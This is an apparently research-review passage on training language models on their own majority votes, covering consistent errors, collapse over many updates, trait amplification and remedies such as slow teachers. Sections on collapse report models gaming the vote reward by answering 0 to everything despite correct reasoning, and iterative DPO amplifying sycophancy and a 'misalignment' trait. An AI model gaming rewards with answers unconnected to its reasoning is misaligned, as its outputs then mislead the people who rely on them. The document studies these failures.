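Sometimes the correct answer is not among the model's sampled answers even before training. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied questions on which a model gives the same wrong answer every time. They counted an error as consistent if the greedy answer and 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 were all wrong and all meant the same thing.

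Tan and colleagues tested nine Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. Compared with smaller models, larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many consistent ones, or slightly more. Consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of mistakes as models get larger. The causes are uncertain, but the researchers suggest that common misconceptions in the training data or biases from supervised fine-tuning may be responsible.

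When a vote is unanimous, ScPO samples more responses at a higher temperature to find one to reject. This is risky because, if the unanimous answer is wrong, the rare dissenting response might be the only correct one, and ScPO would use it as the rejected response.

### What the votes can and cannot reveal

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* calls wrong majorities "generally unidentifiable without external supervision". Suppose a model gives its most common answer to each of two questions with probability 0.9, and that answer is right for one question and wrong for the other. In a single round of votes, the counts follow the same distribution for both questions, so no rule that uses only the counts can distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. Past results may show that answers with a 90% vote share are usually correct, but can't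 identify the exceptions.

Tan and colleagues compared several ways of spotting errors by their AUROC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 0.5. The ranges below cover four models and two sets of questions.

| Evidence | Consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of meanings among ten samples | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
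| Average token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| The model's own judgement of its answer | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Classifier on the model's internal vectors | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| The same, plus a second model's vectors | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

The first row is close to true by definition, since Tan and colleagues used agreement among answers to identify consistent errors. The other rows are more informative. A model's judgement of its own answer was usually better than chance, so a model can contain information about a confident mistake that the votes don't show. The classifiers did better still, but they had learned from answers labelled right or wrong, which is a form of outside supervision.

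The reasoning behind an answer may also help show whether it is right. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, split each solution into steps and measured how probable the model found each candidate answer after every step. In correct solutions, the model tended to favour the final answer early, while in wrong ones it switched between answers for longer. Using this pattern as a reward in reinforcement learning, they raised Llama-3.2 3B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 47.0% to 51.2%, close to the 51.8% it reached with gold labels. But they left out questions on which all the samples agreed, because there was no rival answer to compare, so their method can't expose a unanimous mistake.

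Comparing votes over several rounds has a similar weakness, because it can't reveal a wrong answer that wins every time. TTRL-Guard slightly reduces the reward on problems whose majority answer has rarely changed, but it does so equally for problems the model has always got right.

A second model is often useful because it makes different mistakes. When Qwen2.5 14B made a consistent error, Llama-3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. The second model was five times as large, so some of the difference may reflect better knowledge. But smaller models helped too. Adding the internal vectors of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised the AUROC for Qwen2.5 7B's consistent errors on science questions from 0.83 to 0.85. For some problems, a simple calculation is enough. In the example of the four players, checking that wins equal losses would rule out the answer 3.

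### Masking wrong labels and buying correct ones

Gold labels show whether the most common answer is wrong, but they cost money. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, masking the wrong majority labels kept reinforcement learning stable, but it required a gold label for every question. The researchers therefore asked how much they could achieve with gold labels for only 20% of the questions.

Some wrong labels do more damage than others. In this version of reinforcement learning, a response gets a reward of one if it matches the label and zero otherwise. The program then subtracts the question's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. In the four-player example, the majority label gives +1.73 to each of the two responses that said 3, and −0.58 to every other response, including the correct one. The gold label gives +2.65 to the correct response and −0.38 to the rest. Correcting the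 label is more valuable when the distance between these two lists of numbers is greater.

Calculating that distance requires the gold label, so the researchers trained two small classifiers to estimate it from the model's internal vectors, the lengths of the responses and the distribution of votes. The resulting method, CARE, trains the classifiers on gold labels as it obtains them. For the two models below, CARE keeps the majority label for the 25% of questions where that label seems most reliable, obtains gold labels for the 20% where a correction seems most valuable, and drops the other 55%.

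| Labels used in reinforcement learning | Mathematics, Qwen3 4B | Mathematics, Qwen3 8B | Logic, Qwen3 4B | Logic, Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.72 | 25.39 | 4.48 | 12.42 |
| Majority labels only | 32.03 | 36.52 | 26.29 | 9.35 |
| 20% gold at random, the rest majority | 32.15 | 35.46 | 29.58 | 10.54 |
| CARE, with 20% gold | 37.07 | 43.59 | 85.33 | 90.96 |
| All gold | 41.14 | 44.59 | 90.17 | 92.71 |

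Getting gold labels for randomly chosen questions made almost no difference as long as the model also trained on majority labels for all the others. On mathematics, these gold labels worked better when the model trained on the gold-labelled questions alone. Much of CARE's advantage may therefore come from leaving out doubtful labels, not just from choosing which ones to correct.

Training on majority labels made Qwen3 8B worse at the logic puzzles, which ask which of three to eight people always tell the truth and which always lie. By contrast, DPO on consensus pairs helped a model that started with similar accuracy on ZebraLogic. The number of possible answers may partly explain the difference. A puzzle about three people has only eight possible answers, while most sizes of ZebraLogic table have more than a thousand possible solutions, so wrong responses are far more likely to agree by chance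 on the puzzles. The training methods also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

In Prasad and colleagues' experiments with DPO, gold labels made much less difference, adding less than three points to ScPO's accuracy. But ScPO had already removed questions with weak majorities and ran for only two rounds, so wrong labels could do less damage.

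## What happens over many rounds of self-training?

Each round of consensus training makes a model's answers agree more, so the next round's votes look more decisive, even where the majority is wrong. ScPO has run for two or three rounds without reported collapse. Reinforcement learning that recounts the votes at every update often improves a model for hundreds of updates before its performance collapses.

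### How agreement feeds on itself

He and colleagues calculate how far one round of reinforcement learning can push a majority answer. With a reward of one for matching the majority answer and zero otherwise, the exact solution behind DPO multiplies the probability of every majority response by e^(1/β) before rescaling. If the majority answer had a total probability of p, its new probability is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

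The formula is simpler in terms of log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p):

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{\beta}.$$

Each round adds 1/β to the log-odds of the majority answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

Suppose β is 1 and the model gives a particular wrong answer 60% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.41. One round raises the log-odds to 1.41, or a probability of 80%, and a second raises it to 2.41, or 92%. The increases build up because each round starts from the latest model and uses it as the reference model.

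Now suppose every round starts from the original model and keeps it as the reference. The wrong answer still wins the vote, so the reward is the same. But the calculation starts at 60% each time, so the result is always 80%.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, restarting each round | 60% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong answer, continuing from the latest model | 60% | 80% | 92% | 97% |
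| Chance that it gets at least 6 of 8 votes, continuing | 32% | 80% | 98% | over 99% |
| Chance that it gets all 8 votes, continuing | 2% | 17% | 50% | 77% |

Rising agreement can largely offset a stricter vote threshold. For GSM8K, ScPO requires four votes out of eight in the first round and six in the second. The wrong answer in this example has an 83% chance of passing the first threshold and an 80% chance of passing the second.

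ScPO also stops training on a question once the vote is unanimous, unless the extra samples include a different answer. Reinforcement learning stops learning from such a question too, because no response scores above the average. If the model is converging on a wrong answer, training on that question therefore stops only once the vote for that answer is unanimous.

The same arithmetic applies to correct majorities, so restarting would hold back the gains as well as the errors.

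In real training, one reinforcement-learning update covers only part of the distance to the exact solution. With DPO, if the same answer is always chosen, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the chosen and rejected answers widens, so the size of a round's effect depends on how long the round lasts. The protection a fixed reference model provides also depends on β. Two of the reinforcement-learning studies described below set the corresponding coefficient to 0.001. Taken at face value, the formula then lets the log-odds rise by 1,000, which is practically no limit.

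Each round of ScPO starts from the latest model, so its effects can build up. Prasad and colleagues found that the vote share of the most common answer rose with each round. Accuracy rose too, so the higher vote share is not a bad sign in itself. But the gains had nearly stopped by the third round, and the researchers did not train for longer, so their results don't show what would happen over many more rounds.

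### Traits that grow from one round to the next

The closest experimental test of this loop with DPO uses personality traits instead of answers. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models a trait and then trained them on their own outputs for several rounds. They always used the latest model's response as the chosen one in each pair, rather than ranking responses by consensus or score.

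The study covered seven traits:

- "lucky", a superstitious optimism
- "bliss", a mystical and emotional tone
- misanthropy
- hopelessness
- sycophancy
- pessimism about the chipmaker Nvidia's shares
- "misalignment", which came from examples of reckless financial advice, such as putting a whole bonus into one start-up.

The DPO experiments used four of these (lucky, bliss, misanthropy and misalignment) and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They worked as follows:

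1. Train the initial model on 100 pairs. The chosen responses are ready-made examples of the trait, and the rejected ones come from the initial model.
2. Take between 40 and 160 new prompts, mostly requests for advice. The latest model writes the chosen response to each, and the initial model writes the rejected one.
3. Train the latest model on these pairs, with itself as the reference model, and return to step 2.

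GPT-4o-mini gave each model's answers to 12 test prompts two scores from 1 to 100, one for the strength of the trait and one for coherence. A run counted as amplification if its trait score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above the step 1 model's. The threshold was meant to exclude ordinary variation between runs.

The lucky and bliss traits grew strongly, reaching an extreme in some runs. Misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment barely grew. In the main set of experiments on the lucky trait, it grew in every run with 80 or more pairs per round. Most of these models remained coherent, but three trained with a small β and many pairs did not.

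The traits mostly stopped growing when each round restarted from the initial model and also used it as the reference. Roe and colleagues found one exception, which combined 600 pairs per round with a constant rather than declining learning rate. Even then, the score stopped rising after the second round. This resembles the arithmetic above, in which a restarted model goes from 60% to 80% and stays there.

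Supervised fine-tuning seldom amplified anything. In one version, each new model started afresh and trained on free-form documents written by the previous model. Only 12 of 270 runs met the test for amplification.

Training on chat responses gave similarly fragile results. With 24 examples in the initial training, the lucky trait grew in two runs, but with 26 it almost disappeared. Roe and colleagues used new random seeds to repeat runs that had shown amplification across several traits. Amplification recurred in 43 of 170 repeats when they kept the model that already had the trait, but in only one of 170 when they retrained that model too. Larger data sets usually preserved a trait without strengthening it, in one case for at least 20 rounds.

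Restarting can't fully explain the difference between the two kinds of training, because Roe and colleagues also ran the document experiment without restarts and found no significant amplification. Unlike supervised training, DPO also uses a rejected response. Supervised training copies the previous model, so its biases tend to stay about as strong or weaken. DPO pushes the model towards its latest outputs and away from earlier ones, so it can overshoot.

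The lucky trait grew reliably when the rejected responses came from the initial model, and also when they came from the model two rounds earlier. Roe and colleagues expect the trait to grow whenever the model that writes the chosen responses has more of it than the model that writes the rejected ones.

Applying the result to consensus pairs calls for caution, mainly because both responses in ScPO come from the same model, so there is no built-in push away from an older one. A trait would grow only if the common answers showed more of it than the rare ones. Roe and colleagues' pairs are closer to what a company would collect if it kept retraining a model on feedback from users who prefer the newest version. Their experiments show that DPO can strengthen a tendency round after round, but they don't show how often training on consensus pairs would do so.

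### Hundreds of updates

Online reinforcement learning repeats the self-training loop much faster. The model answers a small batch of questions, a program counts the votes, and the model is updated once before the next batch. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B this way, with 16 questions per update and 32 responses to each.

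In training on DAPO, a set of about 17,400 competition problems, the model that used votes as labels at first improved on three held-out competitions about as fast as the one that used gold labels. Its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates, when it had seen at most 55% of the questions, and then collapsed, while the gold-label model kept improving. At its peak, the vote-trained model was about twice as accurate as before training and had reached 75% of the gold-label model's final accuracy.

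Training on MATH or on past AIME problems matched the best gold-label results. But on MATH too, accuracy collapsed when training went beyond two passes through the questions.

The collapse on DAPO coincided with a sudden jump in the model's self-reward, the share of responses that match the majority. The model also moved abruptly away from its starting point. Shafayat and colleagues read its outputs and found almost random text, followed by nearly the same final answer whatever the question. Giving the same answer every time maximises the self-reward, because every response then matches the majority.

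Sometimes the model still reasons correctly but gives the wrong final answer. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, describe a Qwen2.5 3B model after 846 updates with majority-vote rewards on science questions. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, it correctly calculated that 68.4 grams of sucrose were needed, then gave 0 as its final answer. For a question about the top speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. Both responses earned the full reward because all the others also gave 0. Rahman and colleagues print only these two responses, but report that the model gave the same answer regardless of the problem.

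*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar case. A model trained on majority votes correctly added 109 and 33 to get 142, then gave 0 as its answer. In all these examples, the model could still do the calculation. The votes count only final answers, so training can raise the reward by teaching the model to give answers that don't follow from its reasoning.

Better training settings postpone the collapse but don't seem to prevent it. He et al. tuned the sampling temperature, batch size, number of responses and strength of the pull towards the reference model. Nearly every run on the large DAPO dataset eventually got worse, and the most stable combination lasted about 1,000 updates.

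### The number of questions and the starting model

Repeating the same questions apparently does not cause the collapse. He and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B on subsets of DAPO of different sizes, always for 600 updates of 32 questions each. The model remained stable with a subset of 32 questions, each of which it saw 600 times, and with a subset of 128. It collapsed with subsets of 512 or more, even though it saw each question in the largest subset only about once.

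The model trained on 32 questions moved less than half as far from its starting point as the one trained on 512. He et al. suggest that it adjusted its answers to those particular questions without changing its general behaviour. Shafayat et al. give a similar explanation for a stable run on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model soon settled on an answer to each problem, after which it could learn nothing more from the votes. With a large data set, the model keeps seeing new questions, and learning one answer to give to all of them may be easier than learning the mathematics. This can happen only if the updates from different questions push the model in the same direction.

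Training on a small set of questions limits the damage to performance on other problems, but it doesn't make the labels any better. In a deliberately extreme run, He and colleagues chose 32 questions on which the model's majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 updates, none of its majority answers to those questions were correct, although its accuracy on two other sets of competition problems rose.

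Small sets are not always safe, however, since both of PC-Dr.DPO's collapses happened on the 30 problems of AIME 2025.

The starting model matters at least as much as the data. He et al. trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, using a reward based on confidence instead of votes. On 22 problems, the model became more certain of its most probable answer, but training didn't change whether that answer was correct. On the other three, two wrong answers became correct and one correct answer became wrong.

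Models also differ in how long they can train before collapsing. With majority-vote rewards, Llama-3.1 8B collapsed within 40 updates, while a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been fine-tuned on reasoning stayed stable throughout. He et al. then compared seven models under settings that speed up collapse, and the models lasted between 14 and 195 updates. Those that lasted longer generally gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with gold labels.

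They propose this as an efficient way to choose a model for such training, and say it needs no gold labels. But they define collapse as the point at which reward accuracy falls below 1%, and they define that accuracy by comparing the rewards with gold-label rewards.

Rahman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with different models. Only the Qwen models with extra mathematical pretraining improved reliably when trained on majority votes. Llama-3.2 3B did not at first, but it made modest gains after supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning, and larger gains if it had also been trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text beforehand. Fine-tuning on the final solutions alone did not help. This preparation uses a lot of outside data, so any gains that follow are only partly due to the votes.

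### Why a few rounds of DPO may behave differently

ScPO and online reinforcement learning both reward agreement, but they differ in several ways that could affect stability.

| | ScPO | Shafayat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
| How often the votes are counted | Once per round, for two or three rounds | At every update, for hundreds of updates |
| Questions with a split vote | Dropped | Kept |
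| Responses used per question | 2 of 8 or 16 | All 32 that have a readable answer |
| Reference model | The model at the start of the round | The model before training, with a weak pull |

A round of DPO contains many updates, so comparing three rounds with 600 updates exaggerates the difference in training. How often the votes are counted probably matters more. ScPO fixes the labels during each round, so if the model starts answering 0 to everything, it gains nothing, because 0 was not the chosen answer. In online reinforcement learning, the labels change with the model's answers, so the same behaviour gets a full reward as soon as it is common enough to win the vote.

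Shafayat and colleagues counted the votes once, using the model before this training, and then ran reinforcement learning on those fixed labels. Training was much more stable than with fresh votes, and accuracy was comparable. This suggests that recounting causes much of the instability, rather than reinforcement learning alone.

DPO does not always prevent collapse either, since PC-Dr.DPO, which builds new pairs at every step, sometimes collapsed. ScPO with hundreds of very short rounds might therefore behave much more like online reinforcement learning.

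Dropping questions with split votes probably helps as well. Shafayat and colleagues kept only the third of the DAPO questions on which the model's answers agreed most, a selection that requires no gold labels. Reinforcement learning on this subset continued for three passes without the usual collapse and reached about the same accuracy as gold-label training on the full set. The questions with the most agreement tend to be the easiest, so the subset had fewer wrong majorities to begin with. ScPO applies a similar filter in every round, but more questions pass it as agreement rises.

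### Stopping early and starting again

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO (about 170 questions) with gold labels and used it to choose when to stop. Accuracy on all the held-out competitions peaked at nearly the same time, so a small labelled set was enough to find a model close to its best. Prasad and colleagues used the same safeguard for ScPO.

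Early stopping preserves the gains but can't extend them. On DAPO, it would have kept the model at its peak of 75% of the gold-label result. It also requires some gold labels. Without them, a sudden jump in agreement is a useful warning sign, but in Shafayat and colleagues' runs the jump came at the same time as the loss of accuracy, so anyone relying on it would need to have saved earlier versions of the model.

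Restarting targets the build-up directly. Roe and colleagues recommend limiting the number of DPO rounds that build directly on one another. A restarted model can still learn from labels that the latest model produced, so some of the progress carries over. In the arithmetic at the start of this section, however, a correct majority also stays at 80%, which is a drawback for a method that is supposed to improve over several rounds.

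Restarting the model is also different from keeping the labels fixed. Roe and colleagues generated new responses with the latest model in every round and reset only the starting point and reference model to the original. Shafayat and colleagues kept training the model and held only the labels constant. None of the studies described here compared the two approaches on consensus pairs.

### A slower teacher

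Fixed labels are stable, but they can't improve as the model does. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a second copy of the model, the teacher, which changes slowly. In this version of Co-rewarding, the teacher answers each question eight times, and the model in training, the student, earns a reward for matching the teacher's majority answer. After each update, the teacher's parameters move a little towards the student's:

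$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{student}}.$$

The value of α rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training, so each update moves the teacher 1% of the way toward the student at first and 0.01% at the end. At 1%, the teacher takes about 70 updates to absorb half of a lasting change in the student. A student that suddenly answers 0 to everything would earn almost no reward in the meantime, because the teacher's votes would still go to other answers.

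In the second version of Co-rewarding, another model, Qwen3 32B, rephrases each question without changing its mathematical content. The majority answer to the original question then serves as the label for responses to the rephrased one, and vice versa. A wrong answer that depends on the wording should win the majority vote for only one wording.

Both versions use reinforcement learning. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 after training on about 14,000 DAPO questions.

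| Source of labels | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B | Llama-3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.4 | 71.2 | 39.2 |
| The model's own majority | 78.6 | 73.4 | 42.8 |
| Majority on the rephrased question | 78.4 | 73.8 | 46.0 |
| Majority of the slow teacher | 80.6 | 77.8 | 49.8 |
| Slow teacher and rephrasing | 81.6 | 79.2 | 48.6 |
| Gold labels | 86.6 | 83.6 | 49.4 |

Ordinary majority voting collapsed in these experiments, so its surprisingly good scores presumably come from versions of the models saved before the collapse. The slow teacher kept training stable on both MATH and DAPO. It did as well as gold labels for Llama, but scored about six points lower than them for the two Qwen models.

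The teacher's slow updates contributed to this. With a teacher that never changed, accuracy fell from 80.6% to 78.0% for Qwen3 8B and from 49.8% to 45.0% for Llama. The fixed teacher's labels hardly changed in accuracy during training, while the updated teacher's became steadily more accurate. With ordinary majority voting, label accuracy rose briefly and then fell almost to zero.

Rephrasing was less reliable, keeping training stable on MATH but not on DAPO. Zhang and colleagues suggest that MATH questions may lend themselves to more varied rewording. Better rewording still can't help when a model makes the same mistake on both versions of a question, either because it answers 0 to everything or because it has a misconception that doesn't depend on the wording.

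Some of the benefit of rephrasing comes from having more questions. Qwen3 8B scored 89.8% on GSM8K after training on the original MATH questions with ordinary voting. Adding the rephrased questions, still with ordinary voting, raised the score to 93.5%, and exchanging labels between the two versions raised it only to 93.7%. Exchanging labels made more of a difference on MATH-500, where the corresponding scores were 79.8%, 80.2% and 81.2%.

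A slow teacher's delay protects against mistakes that appear suddenly during training, but not against mistakes the student already made at the start. The teacher begins as a copy of the student, so it has the same wrong majorities, and training rewards the student for repeating them.

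## Do errors cancel out or add up across questions?

Training on a wrong label changes parameters that the model also uses to answer every other question. If the mistakes behind these labels are unrelated, most of their effects cancel. If the mistakes push the model in the same direction, their effects add up, and using more questions per update doesn't remove them. Two studies from October 2026 analyse this for reinforcement learning with majority-vote rewards. Part of the argument probably holds for DPO too, at least early in training.

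### One update from many questions

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) point out in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that training a model on its own majority votes apparently teaches it something new. This is puzzling, because a majority vote returns the answer the model already favours. In one earlier reinforcement-learning experiment, such training raised the majority accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math 7B on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%.

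Their explanation is that each training step makes one change to the parameters, which combines the updates from a whole batch of questions the model has answered. On Qwen3 1.7B, a small step based on one question changed the model's output on that question less than twice as much as a step based on a different question did. In batches of 64 or more, a question's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, on all three models they checked.

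A wrong label therefore has little influence even on its own question. In the first training batch for Qwen3 4B, Wilson and colleagues examined 76 questions with wrong majority answers and calculated that the combined update would still make correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

### Why unrelated errors cancel

Let G_gold be the update that a batch would produce with gold labels, and G_vote the update it produces with majority labels. The two differ only because of questions on which the majority is wrong. Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into two parts:

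$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-s)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp.$$

The number s is the shrinkage. If s is 0.2, the model moves 80% as far in the gold direction as it would with gold labels, which is much like using a lower learning rate. E_⊥ is the misdirection, the part of the update at right angles to the gold direction.

If B arrows of equal length all point the same way, their sum grows in proportion to B. If their directions are unrelated, it grows only in proportion to √B. Gold updates from different questions have some direction in common, presumably because the questions require some of the same skills, so in large batches they outgrow unrelated errors. The length M of the misdirection, relative to the gold update, is given by

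$$M^2 = \varepsilon\,r^2\,\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,c_e}{1+(B-1)\,c_g}.$$

- ε is the share of questions with a wrong majority label.
- r is the typical size of one question's error relative to one question's gold update.
- c_e is the average alignment between the errors on different questions. It is zero if they are unrelated and one if they are identical.
- c_g is the same measure for the gold updates.

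Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong, r is 1 and c_g is 0.02. The table shows M for unrelated errors (c_e = 0) and for errors as well aligned as the gold updates (c_e = 0.02).

| Questions per batch | M, unrelated errors | M, shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

M keeps falling towards zero when the errors are unrelated, but levels off at 0.30 when they are shared. Without shrinkage, an M of 0.30 would turn the update about 17 degrees away from the gold direction.

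Random errors still shrink the expected update. If each reward is flipped at random with probability ε, the expected update is (1 − 2ε) times the gold update. Flipping 30% of rewards leaves the expected update's direction unchanged but makes it 40% as long.

### Measurements on five models

Wilson and colleagues compared the two kinds of label on the same responses. They stored a compressed gradient for each response and calculated the update that each set of labels would produce. They measured agreement by the cosine of the angle between the two updates, which is 1 when the updates point in the same direction.

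Even two gold updates differ when they come from different questions, so the researchers split the questions in half and used the cosine between the two halves' gold updates as a benchmark. They also estimated the cosine for unlimited questions by dividing the agreement between votes and gold labels by the geometric mean of each one's agreement with itself.

| Model | Gold and gold | Votes and gold | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
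|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

An estimated cosine can exceed 1, even though a true cosine can't. On every model, the votes and the gold labels pointed the same way within the margin of error. That margin is fairly wide for the Llama models, where it includes a cosine of 0.921, or an angle of 23 degrees.

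The vote errors on different questions were almost unrelated. On Qwen3 4B, the average cosine between them was 0.0004 or less, about the same as for random rewards. For gold updates it was between 0.007 and 0.022.

These comparisons leave out questions on which every response was right or every response was wrong, because gold labels give no update there. Votes can still give an update when all the responses are wrong but some of them agree. When these questions were included for Qwen3 4B, the corrected cosine stayed close to 1, at 0.985, but the misdirection in the batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75 of the gold update. Questions the model can't answer therefore add a lot of noise, although it seems to cancel in larger batches.

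### Random mistakes and mistakes that follow a rule

Wilson and colleagues then corrupted the gold labels for Qwen3 1.7B in two separate tests. They flipped some labels at random in the first, and in the second they flipped the same share by marking the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. The table gives the corrected cosine with the true gold update.

| Labels flipped | At random | By the length rule |
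|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

When the rule flipped 30% of the labels, the update pointed slightly away from the gold direction. Flipping the same number at random had no detectable effect on the update. This is the clearest evidence that the pattern of errors can matter more than their number, although real errors are unlikely to follow a rule this strictly.

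A shared preference doesn't always change the update's direction this much. Rewards from an off-the-shelf reward model had a corrected cosine of 0.98, even though the model favours certain kinds of response on every question. That deviation is small in one update, but it could matter if training repeated it many times.

### Gold labels still finish ahead

Similar updates led to models of different quality. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B twice on the same questions, once with votes as labels and once with gold labels. After 20 steps, single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with gold labels. Accuracy by majority vote over 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after training on votes, and to 84.5% after training on gold labels.

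Training on votes corrected some wrong majorities on problems the model had not trained on. At the hardest level of MATH-500, 13 of 66 wrong majorities (20%) became correct after 20 training steps, compared with the 7% expected to change through resampling alone. Only 3 of 68 correct majorities became wrong.

Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not close the gap with gold labels, so noise within each batch is probably not the cause. A small error shared across steps may be part of the cause. Between the third and eleventh steps, the errors at different steps had an average cosine of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.400 for gold updates. The sum of the errors grew slightly faster than it would have if they were unrelated. The runs lasted only 26 steps, so they don't show whether this shared error would eventually cause a collapse.

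### How undecided questions amplify a shared push

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, studies how a shared error can grow from almost nothing. The model in the theory answers N yes-or-no questions. For question i, the log-odds of "yes" are

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v.$$

The parameter u_i affects only question i, while v affects every question, and λ sets how strongly. In a language model, v could stand for a preference for a particular number or answer format.

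Training samples three answers to a question and rewards those that match the majority. If p is the probability of "yes", the average pull on z is

$$F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

The pull is towards "yes" when p is above one half and towards "no" when it is below. Over time, each question changes at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\,\bar F,$$

where η is the learning rate and F̄ is the average pull over all N questions. The first term makes the model more confident in its own answer to question i, and it gets weaker as N grows because training visits each question less often. The second term comes from v, which every question updates, so it doesn't weaken.

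Suppose the model answers "yes" with probability 60% on half of the questions and 40% on the other half. The pulls are +0.048 and −0.048, so they cancel and v doesn't change. If random noise then raises all the log-odds by 0.2, the probabilities become about 65% and 45%. The pulls become +0.067 and −0.025, which average +0.021, so v moves further towards "yes".

If the probabilities start at 90% and 10%, the same push changes them to about 92% and 12%. The pulls are then +0.064 and −0.080, and their average of −0.008 moves v back. Training amplifies a common push on questions where the model is less than about 79% certain, and counteracts it where the model is more certain.

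### The critical number of questions

Training makes the model more confident on each question, so this amplification doesn't last. Collapse happens if the shared push grows large enough to change answers before most questions are settled. With more questions, settling them takes longer and the push has more time to grow. Ding estimates the critical number as

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln\!\big(F^*/F(a)\big)}.$$

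- δ is the size of the initial push from sampling noise.
- λ is the strength of the shared parameter, as before.
- a is the initial confidence, measured as the distance of the log-odds from zero.
- F* is the largest value that F can take, about 0.096, which it reaches at the 79% changeover.

Suppose λ is 0.1 and a is 0.5, so the model gives its preferred answer 62% of the time. The second logarithm is then 0.514. Ding's simulations suggest a numerator of about 2.6, which makes the critical number about 510. In the simulations with these settings, it was 536. Halving λ would roughly quadruple the critical number.

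Accuracy stayed near 80% below the critical number. Above it, accuracy fell to 50%, and nearly all the simulated responses eventually matched the majority. When the model started above the 79% threshold on every question, no answer ever changed, even with thousands of questions. Making the batches 16 times larger only roughly doubled the critical number, so large batches do little to prevent this kind of error.

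The theory may explain why He and colleagues saw collapse with 512 questions but not with 128. It also shows why training on each question only once does not protect against collapse, because every question updates v.

Learning can also spread in a helpful way. If becoming more confident in one answer makes the model more confident in its existing answers to other questions, those answers settle sooner. In the theory, this effect prevents collapse if it is strong enough, however many questions there are.

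### Tests on a small Transformer

Ding tested the theory on a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models. It had to decide whether the first three of six digits added up to more than the last three. After brief training with correct labels, the standard version was 82% to 89% accurate. Ding then used reinforcement learning with majority votes.

For one of these networks at the normal sampling temperature, none of six runs collapsed with 16 questions, but all six did with 512 or more. More runs collapsed when the temperature was raised, which makes the network less certain.

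Ding used a modified network to test whether a shared direction was necessary for collapse. The network processed each input twice, the second time with the two halves swapped, and subtracted one output from the other, so any shift that was the same for all inputs cancelled. None of its 168 runs collapsed, but 335 of 336 runs did when Ding added a strong shared parameter back in.

The numerical predictions were much less successful. Ding measured the initial network's confidence and shared connections, then used them to simulate each experiment. The average predicted chance of collapse was 46%, but 71% of runs collapsed. The simulations correctly predicted whether most runs would collapse in 71% of settings. Always predicting collapse would have been correct in 73%. The simulations were better at ranking runs by their risk of collapse, with an AUROC of 0.87.

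For one network, the theory predicted almost no growth in the shared push, yet 17 of 42 runs collapsed. The connections between questions can change during training, but they changed little in this network, so the failure remains unexplained. Ding did not test the theory on pretrained language models.

### Why balancing the answers isn't enough

If collapse means giving the same answer to everything, a natural remedy is to reward the model for variety. Ding added a bonus for keeping the overall numbers of "yes" and "no" answers balanced, measured by the entropy of the average answer distribution in the batch. The theory predicts that a bonus weight above one half will always damp the shared push towards one answer.

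In the simplified model, the bonus prevented collapse and kept accuracy at about 78%. In the Transformer, 7 of 8 runs collapsed without the bonus, and none of 24 collapsed when the bonus had a weight of at least one half. But accuracy stayed close to chance. The network confidently answered "yes" to about half of the questions and "no" to the rest, in a pattern mostly unrelated to the sums.

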